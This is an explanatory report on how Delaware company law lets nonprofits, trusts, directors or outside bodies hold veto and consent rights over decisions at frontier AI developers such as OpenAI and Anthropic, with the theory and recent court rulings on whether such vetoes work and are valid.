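# Board-level veto and consent rights for safety stakeholders at frontier AI developers

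## What a board veto is and who might hold one

A board veto is a right that prevents a company from validly taking specified decisions without the agreement of a particular person or body. Company lawyers usually call this a consent right and the decisions it covers reserved matters. Venture capital funds and joint venture partners have long negotiated such rights to protect their investments. More recently, a few frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have given a say of some kind to parties charged with protecting safety or a public mission, such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's trust.

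A safety stakeholder is any person or body with a safety role in a company's governance. A safety director is a director who is chosen by a safety stakeholder or answers to one. People use "veto" loosely for the powers these parties hold. Some can block a decision, while others can only get advance notice of it or choose some of the people who will vote on it. Telling these powers apart requires a little knowledge of company law.

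### Boards, shareholders and their documents

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board oversees the company, and officers such as the chief executive run it from day to day. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware companies, so the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets their default rules. Under that law, the board manages the company's business or directs others who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this plenary power and places it with the directors, not the shareholders. A shareholder who objects to a product launch normally has no vote on it, but can vote to replace the directors.

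Three kinds of document can change the defaults. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. The bylaws are the company's internal rules on matters such as the number of directors and the quorum, which is the minimum attendance for a board meeting to make valid decisions. A shareholders' agreement is a private contract among shareholders, usually with the company as a party. The charter outranks the other two. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove says that, of the standard documents for an American venture investment, the charter carries the most weight and is the only one filed with a government agency. The charter can also divide shares into classes with different rights. In a typical start-up, the founders and staff hold common stock, the investors hold preferred stock, and each class may elect its own directors.

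A start-up's board usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and budgets, and guides long-term strategy, including a sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Stockholders elect directors and vote on a short list of fundamental changes, chiefly mergers, the sale of substantially all the assets, dissolution and most charter amendments. Those changes generally need board approval too. A merger agreement may also let a board call off the merger after stockholders have approved it (Justia, *2024 Delaware Code*, 2024). A charter amendment can require separate approval from a subset of stockholders. According to Emeritz and Broderick's *Delaware Guidance on Approval of Charter Amendments*, that requirement can come from the statute, the charter itself or side agreements.

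Both developers are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's charter states that its public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). PBC status broadens what directors must consider but does not give anyone a veto.

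### From advance notice to a binding consent right

A safety stakeholder's say can take at least eight forms, here roughly from weak to strong.

| Form | Who acts | At what level | If the holder stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The company tells the holder | Outside the board | The company goes ahead |
| Observer's seat | A non-voting attendee | Board meeting | The company goes ahead |
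| Power to appoint directors | The holder chooses; the directors vote | Usually shareholders, then board | Sitting directors stay, or a seat stays empty |
| Supermajority | Enough directors to deny the threshold | Board | A director who attends and abstains in effect votes no |
| Named-director consent | One particular director, or one of a few | Board | The resolution fails |
| Committee approval | A majority of the committee | Committee of the board | The decision waits |
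| Class consent | Holders of one class of shares | Shareholders | The company may not proceed |
| Contractual approval right | Whomever the contract names | Set by the contract | The company may not proceed, unless the contract treats silence as a yes |

The weakest form is a right to advance notice, and a government holds one. After Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) included advance notice to that office of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice alone can't block a change, so its value depends on what else the holder can do in the time it provides. An attorney general can at least threaten to go to court, but a purely advisory body has less leverage. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes how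 Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors, publishes model contracts that many start-ups adapt. Under its investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025), an observer may attend all board meetings and receives the same papers as the directors, but has no vote. The company may exclude the observer from any part of a meeting that touches on legal advice, trade secrets or a conflict of interest. At an AI developer, this exception could keep a safety observer out of many discussions, since the details of an unreleased model are very likely trade secrets. An optional "fall-away" clause ends the observer's rights just before the company lists on a stock exchange.

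The power to appoint directors is the first form that carries votes, and its strength depends on who can remove the appointee. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director of a Delaware corporation without cause. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Under NVCA's model charter, the *Certificate of Incorporation*, a seat that the class fails to fill also stays vacant until the class fills it. A safety stakeholder that was slow to appoint a director would therefore keep its seat but lose the vote while the seat was vacant.

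A supermajority is a threshold above one half, which a Delaware company can set in its charter or bylaws. Named-director consent requires the approval of particular directors. Under optional wording in the NVCA model charter, the board can approve certain matters only if the directors elected by the preferred stockholders, or a majority of them, are in favour. NVCA added this wording in 2018 because, according to JD Supra, a director's veto that appears only in a side agreement is open to challenge. The wording applies only while the director in question is serving, so a vacancy in a safety director's seat would suspend the veto.

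Committee approval moves the decision to a smaller group of directors. A Delaware committee can exercise most of the board's powers, but it cannot amend the bylaws or approve a merger in the full board's place. It can still have the power to refuse. Delaware law gives legal protection to a deal with a controlling stockholder if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approved it and the board had given that committee authority to reject it. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at every AI start-up. Such a committee's powers may not last, because they come from a board resolution or the bylaws, and a board can usually rewrite its own resolutions.

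Class consent moves a decision from the board to the holders of a class of shares. MoFo ScaleUp, a law firm's guide for start-ups, defines protective provisions as a list of actions that a company cannot take without investors' approval, which the investors may give either as stockholders or through the board. A director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, even if one investor picked that director, whereas a stockholder can generally vote as it pleases. NVCA accordingly describes named-director consent as a frequent compromise between a class vote and ordinary board approval. A safety stakeholder with its own class of shares can therefore refuse a deal because it is dangerous, but a safety director must be able to justify the refusal under those duties. Under Justia's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021), stockholders who act without a meeting must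 sign enough consents to carry the vote, so a class holder can also withhold consent by not responding.

The contractual approval right has the widest reach. Another provision of the Delaware Code lets a company agree not to take specified actions until one or more named persons or bodies approve, as long as the term does not contradict the charter. However, a contract may well provide a weaker remedy than class consent. Schuett and colleagues point out that an outside ethics board cannot force a company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach. The deadline for responding also matters a great deal. In NVCA's model agreement, investors have 20 days after a notice to say whether they will buy into a new share issue, and if they don't respond, the company may sell the shares elsewhere. That is a right to buy, not a veto, but a drafter could put the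 same deadline on a consent right, and a holder who was slow or short of staff would then approve actions by default.

### Seven seats, two safety directors

On a board of seven with two safety directors, where everyone attends and each director has one vote, an ordinary resolution needs four votes. The other five directors can pass it even if one of them votes against it, so the two safety directors can only argue and record their dissent. Absences change the numbers, because some thresholds count only the directors present.

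A group of *s* directors on a board of *n* can block a resolution when the votes required exceed *n* − *s*. On a board of seven, two safety directors can therefore block a resolution only if it needs at least six votes. Raising the threshold to five is not enough, because the other five directors can still pass a resolution if they all vote for it. At six, they also need a safety director's vote.

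Requiring six of seven votes lets any two directors block a resolution, not just the two safety directors. If changes to the safety policy needed six votes, two investor-appointed directors could block a stricter policy as easily as the safety directors could block a laxer one. Requiring four votes, including at least one safety director's, avoids this because the safety directors are then the only pair who can block a resolution. Both must withhold their votes to do so, since one safety director and any three colleagues can pass it. Requiring the consent of both safety directors would give each a veto.

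Adding board seats can also defeat the supermajority. If the company adds two seats and leaves the threshold at six votes, the seven directors outside the safety pair have enough votes without the pair. Delaware law by default leaves the size of the board to the bylaws, which the board can amend in many companies. The model charter therefore lists any change in the number of directors, or in the number of votes a director may cast, as an optional reserved matter.

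### Stopping, starting and appointing

Delaware law lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others. If the two safety directors had three votes each and the other five directors had one, the two would hold six of the eleven votes. They could then initiate action by passing an ordinary resolution that every other director opposed, which a veto would not let them do.

In the version with a threshold of six votes, the pair can stop the release of a model. They cannot commission an outside test of it, raise the safety team's budget or withdraw a model that customers already use, because each of those takes at least four votes. A veto can only block changes, so it can keep a poor safety policy in place. A contract can partly address this, because the same Delaware provision that permits approval rights also lets a company promise to take specified actions. A developer could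 in principle bind itself by contract to run certain tests before each release, and the safety stakeholder could then enforce that duty.

The power to appoint directors differs from a veto. A body that fills four of the seven seats may be able to get the board to start things as well as stop them, but it cannot decide any single matter itself. Its directors may disagree with it, and their duties may require them to. It can replace them, but that takes time and may happen only after the vote. A veto holder can block the listed decisions directly but has no power over any others. One body can hold both powers. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director of the for-profit company and also holds vetoes over major transactions. Anthropic's trust acts mainly by appointing directors,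 through a special class of shares.

### Possible holders and the decisions they might want

A nonprofit parent is the most natural holder, because it can own shares and so use class consent or elect directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that the nonprofit was to keep control of the new for-profit company. A trust can hold the same rights without running anything else. Independent directors have better access to information than either, but they owe directors' duties and whoever elected them may remove them. A government could hold a consent right by contract, though the Delaware example provides only for notice. A minority investor who cares about safety could use standard venture financing documents almost unchanged, but the rights tend to lapse when the company goes public or the investor's stake shrinks.

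Staff are unusual because they can have great leverage without any formal right. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. The staff were opposing the directors of a nonprofit whose mission was safety, so staff with a veto would not necessarily use it to promote safety.

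A sale of the company and a change of mission are the easiest decisions to make subject to a veto, because both already go to a formal vote. A change of mission needs one because a PBC states its public benefit in its charter, which takes a vote to amend. NVCA's model list covers mergers, conversions and charter amendments in deliberately broad terms, so as to include reorganisations done only to get around the holders' rights.

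It is harder to apply a veto to the release of a model, a large training run or a change of safety policy. Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment for reducing risk, yet managers may release a model under the board's general direction without any director voting on it. A board-level veto therefore works only if some rule requires the decision to go to the board. A clause on large training runs would also need to define "large". The model charter's item on borrowing leaves a blank for a dollar amount, and this clause would need a comparable figure for cost or computing power, which could go out of date quickly.

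Removing the safety lead raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws or board determine which officers it has and how it chooses them. If the safety lead is a board-appointed officer, the board can reserve the decision to dismiss them for itself. If the lead is an ordinary employee, the chief executive may be able to dismiss them without a board vote, and a safety director might learn of it afterwards.

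## What theory predicts: vetoes that do too little and vetoes that do too much

Company law can give a safety stakeholder the power to refuse, but the stakeholder may not dare to use it, or may use it badly. Critics of the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic usually argue that safety stakeholders will give way to people who want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that this may happen, but argue that a safety stakeholder who answers to nobody can also do too much, and hurt both the investors and its own mission. Both arguments concern boards and trusts with wide powers, so they apply only in part to someone who holds only a veto.

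### How a safety stakeholder gets worn down

The "too little" argument grew out of an older idea about public companies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for these companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company and plans to run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will hardly affect the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to stay in control anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves.

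*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, adapts the idea to private AI companies, which lack dispersed shareholders. It attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An engineer paid only a salary has reason to want a stable employer, while one who also holds shares gains a great deal if a risky bet succeeds. Start-ups give out shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. At OpenAI, a sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft, its main supplier, had comparable power over the company. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be all but paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

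*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) adds investors and founders to the list. Venture investors usually pay in instalments, and a company that has nearly spent the last one has little power to negotiate the terms of the next. It can look for money elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the existing ones have stopped paying. A star founder can threaten to leave. Large technology companies can withhold money and computing power, and deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital raised by generative AI start-ups in 2023.

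A safety stakeholder typically has nothing comparable to withhold, and it may have no ally to push it toward safety. The *Harvard Law Review* note observes that the stockholders who can enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, also expected even creative structures to struggle against the profit motive because AI developers need so much cash.

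### When giving way is the reasonable choice

A stakeholder can give in without being weak or corrupt. Weiss imagines a start-up whose controller cares only about the net benefit to society. The company's first product would be worth *V* to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that but make the product somewhat less profitable. If the company closed, the value to society would be 0. Its investor threatens to close it by cutting off its money unless it releases the product at once without the feature.

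| Value without the feature (*V*) | What the controller does if left alone | What it does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Releases with the feature (5) | Releases nothing (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Releases with the feature (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

The controller gives in only in the last row, where the less safe product still does some good. It would resist there only if it preferred closing the company to releasing a useful product, and Weiss thinks society would be worse off with such "fundamentalists" in charge.

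The example leaves out what the investor would lose by carrying out its threat. Closing the company would wipe out the investor's stake, while the feature would only reduce its profit. If the controller could convince the investor that it would refuse to give in, the investor would probably do better to pay for the feature. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore help even a stakeholder who is privately reasonable. Still, an investor with dozens of other holdings can survive the loss of one company more easily than that company's trustees can.

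OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gives some support to this picture. SoftBank reportedly made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits, and OpenAI did so. The original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, which was its most important power. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and OpenAI could not ignore them.

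The *Harvard Law Review* note considers ways to make a company less dependent on superstakeholders. The company could pay them in cash, raised by selling either bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make drifting from the mission expensive for the existing owners. But enough buyers would be hard to find, since a start-up cannot sell such debt to the general public and few large investors want it.

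### What a refusal leaves in place

A veto holder chooses between a proposal and whatever happens without it. Suppose a developer's managers want to test each new model for two weeks before release, and the safety stakeholder wants twelve. Only the managers can propose changing the current rule, and the stakeholder accepts any proposal at least as close to twelve weeks as that rule. If the rule is eight weeks, the managers cannot shorten it. If it is two weeks, it stays at two, because the stakeholder cannot propose more. If it is sixteen, longer than either side wants, the managers can propose eight and the stakeholder will accept, since both are four weeks from twelve. Without the veto, the managers would choose two weeks in all three cases.

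The veto adds six weeks of testing in two of these cases and none in the other. The stakeholder never has to use it, because managers don't propose what they expect to be refused. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a record without refusals, since managers may take the veto seriously or may know that its holder will never use it.

Often no rule yet covers a new kind of risk, so a veto over rule changes offers no protection against it. Drafters can avoid this problem by requiring the stakeholder's consent for every release. The status quo is then an unreleased model, and managers need the stakeholder's agreement to change it. But a veto cannot always preserve the status quo. A company that spends more than it earns will run out of money if the stakeholder blocks its next funding round, which is roughly the position of Weiss's controller.

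A veto cannot compel a safe action, but its holder may be able to get one in exchange for consent. A stakeholder with no objection to a merger could withhold consent until the managers agreed to twelve weeks of testing. Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's nonprofit may well gain this sort of leverage from its vetoes over major transactions. The holder can also use its leverage to ask for other things. Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled a lawsuit against Unilever, which then owned the ice cream maker, on terms that included donations to groups that the directors' chair would select. Fried and Reiter count this as an abuse of hold-up power. If a safety stakeholder often traded its consent, managers would also learn that they could overcome its objections by offering something in return.

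### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Shareholders can remove ordinary directors, and many companies pay directors partly in shares so that they gain when the company does. But investors cannot remove guardians unless the company has provided for it, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to tie their pay to.

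No one can measure benefit to humanity the way accountants calculate profit every year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* runs into this problem when it considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. Whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, and such awards usually run for three years, while some harms could take decades to appear. The scheme would be even worse for a guardian with a veto, because a bonus for avoiding accidents would reward refusing everything, and a bonus tied to profit would give the guardian the same motives as an investor. Fried and Reiter conclude that a company can at most shield its guardians from pressure.

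Guardians may well give in if they gain nothing by resisting, as the usual criticism predicts. If they have nothing to lose, however, they may pursue their own reading of the mission even if that harms other people. Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own purpose. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but the local licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats, and some of the more safety-minded researchers later left.

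Guardians can also go wrong through ignorance. Weiss distinguishes the harm done by conflicted motives from the harm done by incompetence, and notes that outside directors will rarely understand a new technology as well as the people who built it. Founders may truthfully report that a feature is safe, and directors who distrust them may block it anyway. This gap in knowledge matters more for some products than for others. With an AI system that controls nuclear missiles, the stakes are obvious, and the hard question is the technical one of whether the system will obey. With software that picks songs, the technology is simple but its effect on culture is complex, so an outsider with a policy background may be the better judge. Ignorance doesn't settle whether vetoes do too little or too much, though, since an uninformed director can just as easily approve a dangerous release.

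### How much three firms can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that have combined investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors to override, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies depend on the companies' profits. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave two failures and one firm that has not failed. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic, reasoning that two firms are too few to separate the effects of a structure from the firms' other peculiarities. Fried and Reiter do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, or whether it is good for society that OpenAI has guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

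Public failures are easier to count than quiet successes. Ben & Jerry's arrangement with Unilever lasted about twenty years without open conflict. By the board's account, its objection persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. A safety stakeholder that privately persuaded managers not to go ahead with a dangerous release would leave even less public evidence.

Fried and Reiter treat the OpenAI case as an example of guardians doing too much, while the *Harvard Law Review* note treats it as an example of staff and Microsoft overpowering a board. The board lost because staff and Microsoft were stronger. A board that could have withstood them might have succeeded, so the defeat does not by itself prove that dismissing the chief executive was a mistake. The case is also weak evidence about vetoes, since a consent right alone does not let its holder dismiss a chief executive.

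Fried and Reiter's view of OpenAI's near future is close to that of the critics they set out to correct. They doubt that the present guardians will endanger investors soon, and think those guardians may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. They worry about the long run, because nobody can predict who the later guardians will be or what they will care about. A supporter of vetoes could reply that a short, precise list of reserved matters would constrain even an eccentric successor. The Ben & Jerry's case gives that reply only limited support, because the company's founding documents listed the priorities of its social mission and, in Fried and Reiter's view, the directors still went beyond them.

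### Letting stockholders overrule the guardians

A stockholder override lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians or rewrite their powers. Anthropic has one, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a threat, because directors chosen by the trust will avoid steps that most stockholders would strongly oppose. They also expect stockholders to hold back when humanity is really at risk, because they would either agree with the directors or fear public criticism and government intervention.

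Most developers may have to choose between a safety stakeholder that investors can override and none at all. Weiss expects venture investors to demand a lower share price if outsiders control any sale of the company, and few start-ups can dictate terms as OpenAI and Anthropic could in their early years. Fried and Reiter predict that few other firms will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

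Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians less able to pursue their mission and more likely to do too little. The problem could be worse than they suggest, because guardians and stockholders may disagree about whether humanity is at risk. To a sceptical investor, a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone looks like a good product that unreasonable directors are holding back, and Fried and Reiter expect unreasonable behaviour to trigger the override. The voting stockholders may also include the superstakeholders, who could already threaten to leave or withhold computing power and would now have legal leverage as well. Directors who fear the vote may drop a justified objection without anyone outside the boardroom finding out.

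The effect of a shareholder override depends on the size of the majority it requires. An override that needs nearly all the stock hardly restrains the guardians, because a few mission-minded founders can block it. If it needs two-thirds, a handful of large investors might be enough to pass it. The threshold can also rise as the technology becomes more powerful, as Anthropic's advisers say theirs will.

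### When a rival does the work anyway

A veto binds only one company. Fried and Reiter argue that if just one or two developers have guardians, the others will rush to take up the profitable work those developers abandon. Engineers whose project a guardian has stopped can take it to a competitor or found their own company. The *Harvard Law Review* note similarly argues that investors who do not believe the warnings about AI can put their money into less careful firms. Developers reason this way themselves. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would stop pausing work on potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

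This objection leads several of these scholars to look to governments, whose rules can bind every developer in a country. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes Tallarita, who thought good corporate governance could help during a transition but could not replace public control of catastrophic risk in the long term.

How much a veto achieves in the meantime depends on what it stops and how far ahead the company is. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, refusing to release another changes little. It also matters less if the safety stakeholder gives way, so the objection weakens both the case for vetoes and the complaint that they do too little. If the company is a year ahead, a refusal could delay a dangerous capability by up to a year. Some dangers, such as those caused by a flaw in training, are specific to one model, and a rival's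 release would not necessarily reproduce them. Competitors are less able to undercut a veto over the sale of the company or a change in its mission, because they cannot make those decisions for it.

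## What statutes and courts say: which board vetoes are valid

People who argue over whether safety vetoes do too little or too much assume that a court would uphold them. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are incorporated, whether a court would uphold a veto depends mainly on which document contains it and who signed that document. Changes to the rules in 2024 and 2026 both favoured veto holders.

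### What a charter can contain

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a board manages its company unless the statute or charter provides otherwise. If a charter takes a power away from the board, the section's second sentence gives that power to whomever the charter names. The charter exception does not cover bylaws or contracts, which is why the main disputes have concerned contracts. Section 102(b)(1) also allows a charter to limit the directors' powers in any way that state law does not forbid.

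Section 141(d) allows a charter to give some directors extra votes, and the charter can limit those votes to particular matters. For example, one safety director on a board of seven could have six votes on model releases while each colleague has one. If everyone attends, the six colleagues hold six of the twelve votes, one short of a majority, so they cannot approve a release without the safety director. But the safety director and one ally could approve a release against the other five. A clause that only requires the safety director's consent gives the same veto without this side effect.

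Traditionally, a company could give some directors more power than others only in its charter. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, Laster (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, describes a 1998 example. Another Chancery judge allowed a challenge to a takeover defence that only directors already in office could switch off, because the company's charter gave those directors no special power. A veto given to a named director in a side agreement had the same weakness.

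A supermajority requirement for board votes is harder to lower if it is in the charter rather than the bylaws. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and in many companies so can the board. Under Section 242, repealing a supermajority requirement in the charter takes the same supermajority. If the charter requires six of seven directors to approve a release, five directors cannot start the process of lowering that number to four.

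Section 242 also requires a separate class vote on any charter amendment that would harm the special rights of one class. This vote is in addition to the usual approval by the board and stockholders, and it is required even if the charter doesn't provide for it. A safety stakeholder with its own class of shares can therefore stop the other stockholders from removing its veto by amendment.

They may still be able to remove it through a merger, because Delaware courts judge each legal route to a result separately. Laster recounts that the state's Supreme Court refused in 1936 to let a company cancel unpaid preferred dividends by charter amendment, but in 1940 allowed such a cancellation through a merger. A safety class therefore also needs a vote on mergers, worded to cover any loss of its rights "by merger or otherwise".

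### The Moelis litigation

When the investment bank Moelis & Company first sold shares to the public, it signed an agreement intended to keep its founder, Ken Moelis, in control (Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) summarises the case). The board needed his prior consent for eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers and renaming the company. Nine years later, a pension fund that held shares sued.

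Laster decided the case in February 2024 using a 1956 test, which asks whether an agreement substantially limits directors' freedom to use their own judgment on management policy. He held that the eighteen requirements together went so far that "the Board is not really a board". He did not decide whether a shorter list would have passed. He accepted that the charter could probably have contained much of the agreement, but left some doubt about restrictions on a board's most basic powers, such as approving mergers.

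The ruling made the terms void, so they had never had any effect, and a challenger's delay could not make them enforceable. A contract giving a safety stakeholder control over releases, training runs, budgets and senior appointments would have been at serious risk of being struck down. A contract covering only releases might have survived, and the same veto would probably have been valid in a charter.

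Laster had acknowledged that the legislature could change the rule, and it did so in July 2024, as the law firm McGuireWoods recounts. The new section 122(18) of the Delaware Code permits contractual approval rights in agreements with stockholders, "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The contract must be consistent with the company's charter and contain nothing that would be illegal in a charter. The company's promise must be given in return for something, but the board decides how much is enough, and a stockholder's promise to do or not do something can count. The section also covers older agreements, except those already in litigation on August 1, 2024.

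The Moelis case therefore remained pending, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 result in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The court reasoned that the terms were at worst voidable, because the company could have put them in its charter. A voidable term takes effect unless a court sets it aside, and a challenger can lose by waiting too long. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the three-year period for suing began when the parties adopted the agreement, and the pension fund missed the deadline by about six years. The court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a).

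A contractual safety veto that falls outside section 122(18) now stays in effect until someone challenges it successfully. Investors have about three years to challenge the veto on its face, and they can still challenge a particular use of it later. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), a stockholder lost a challenge to three consent rights partly because her complaint did not allege that anyone had ever exercised them. A safety veto could therefore go unchallenged for years and face its first serious lawsuit when the holder blocks a valuable release.

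### How far a charter veto can now go

In June 2026, Laster approved a settlement over similar rights at Goosehead, an insurance business. He read the Supreme Court's decision to mean that a judge reviewing consent rights in a charter need not ask how much they restrict the board in total or how detailed they are. In his view, charter consent rights can also cover basic board powers, such as approving a merger, and can require consent before the board acts. On this reading, a charter could require a safety stakeholder's approval for releases, large training runs, safety budgets and the dismissal of the safety lead.

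The Supreme Court also accepted that a charter could require a board to fill a vacancy with a person chosen by whoever had nominated the departing director. A safety stakeholder could use such a term to prevent the other directors from leaving its seat empty or filling it themselves.

Much of this is a trial judge's inference from what the Supreme Court did not say, in a case where both sides wanted the settlement approved. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) notes that Laster himself expected the effect on section 141(a) disputes to be hard to predict. But a charter veto does not depend on his reading alone, because the text of section 141(a) has always allowed for one. The remaining doubt concerns extreme cases, such as a charter that leaves the board almost nothing to decide.

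In practice, companies may also agree to weaken contractual vetoes when someone sues. Goosehead's founders had consent rights for as long as they owned 10% of the shares. Under the settlement, the board can act without their consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require this, usually after giving them notice and a hearing. BRP made a similar change, allowing its independent directors to proceed without consent if they agreed unanimously and in good faith. If a safety veto had such an exception, the directors it was meant to restrain would decide when to ignore it, though the holder could challenge their decision in court.

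### A safety body that owns no shares

Section 122(18) covers contracts with current or prospective stockholders, including people who own shares through an intermediary. A safety body that neither owns nor plans to acquire shares cannot sign such a contract. It can still hold the veto, because the company may promise a stockholder to get the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies". The statute gives directors and stockholders as examples but does not limit the phrase to them. A founder could therefore sign the contract and name an independent safety board as the body whose consent the company needs.

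This leaves the safety board dependent on the founder. Two parties to a contract can usually agree to change or cancel it, and an outsider can sue on it only if it gives them enforceable rights. The drafter should therefore give the safety board a right to sue and require its consent to any amendment to the contract. A later charter amendment could also defeat the contract, so charter amendments should require the safety board's consent too.

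Owning one share would be simpler, and section 122(18) sets no minimum. But a stockholder must contract "in its or their capacity as such", so an opponent could argue that a body with a token share was really acting as a private regulator. Moelis, BRP and Goosehead do not settle the point, because the veto holders in all three cases were founders or earlier owners with substantial interests in the business.

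A charter can also give a role to a body without shares. Section 102(d) allows most charter terms to depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how the decision operates. A charter could therefore forbid the release of a specified kind of model until an outside evaluator finds that it meets a stated standard. But an evaluator with no shares has no class vote, so the board and stockholders could remove the term by amendment. A special share with its own class rights is the most secure option, and it also makes the holder a stockholder who can use section 122(18).

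### Directors who refuse and stockholders who refuse

A director with a veto still owes duties to the company and its stockholders, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists as loyalty and care. Before refusing a release, a safety director should read the test results, hear from the managers and decide what is good for the company. The director cannot simply follow instructions from the safety stakeholder that chose them. Judges usually defer to an informed director with no conflict of interest, so a refusal based on the risk of lawsuits, regulation or a disastrous accident would be fairly safe from challenge. In an ordinary company, a director who gave up profit solely to help outsiders would have a weaker defence.

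Stockholders have more freedom to refuse consent. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a majority stockholder did not have to sell its shares merely because a sale would have benefited the minority. A nonprofit or trust that refuses consent as a stockholder must still follow its own governing documents, but it need not show that the refusal is good for investors.

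A stockholder has less of that freedom when it uses a veto to take control of a decision. In *Basho Technologies* (2018), the Court of Chancery held an investor liable after it used its blocking rights to cut off other funding and then pushed the company into a financing on its own terms. Refusing a dangerous release is very different, but a safety stakeholder that blocked every funding round until the company accepted unrelated demands would come closer to Basho, even if it wanted nothing for itself. Under 2025 amendments to section 144, a stockholder entitled to elect most of the board also counts as a controlling stockholder, which gives a court more reason to examine deals that benefit that stockholder.

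Lawyers disagree about whether someone who takes over a board power under a charter must also take on directors' duties. The stockholder who sued Moelis argued that they must, at least for the board's core powers. The Supreme Court did not adopt this argument, and Laster reads its silence as a rejection. Yet section 102(b)(7) lets a charter protect both directors and others who exercise board powers under the charter from some claims for damages. Those others would hardly need protection if they owed no duties. A body that can only refuse a decision probably owes none, but one that makes the decision in the board's place may well owe them.

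The remaining directors also need to know whether they could be liable for obeying a veto. Laster infers that a charter term limiting the board's authority limits its duties to the same extent. If so, an investor could not easily sue the directors for failing to release a model that the charter forbade them to release.

### What public benefit status adds

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes a safety director's refusal easier to defend, because a PBC's directors must balance profit with other interests. Under section 365, a director satisfies this duty with an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A safety director may therefore refuse a profitable release because it would endanger the public. But the same standard protects colleagues who weigh the evidence and vote for the release, so PBC status does little to help anyone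 stop them.

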